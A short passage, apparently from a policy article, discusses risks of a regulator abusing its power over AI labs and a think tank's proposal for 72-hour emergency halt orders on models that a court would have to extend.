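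A regulator can abuse its power as well as lose its independence. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on labs, demand hidden access to models or punish companies that had fallen out of favour. According to ARI, the Trump administration was already regularly blocking releases in the summer of 2026 without specifying its criteria. ARI proposes allowing emergency orders to halt a model, but each would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A lab with a good risk department would be in a stronger position whichever side it took in such a case, because it could show the judge records that its researchers had not written.
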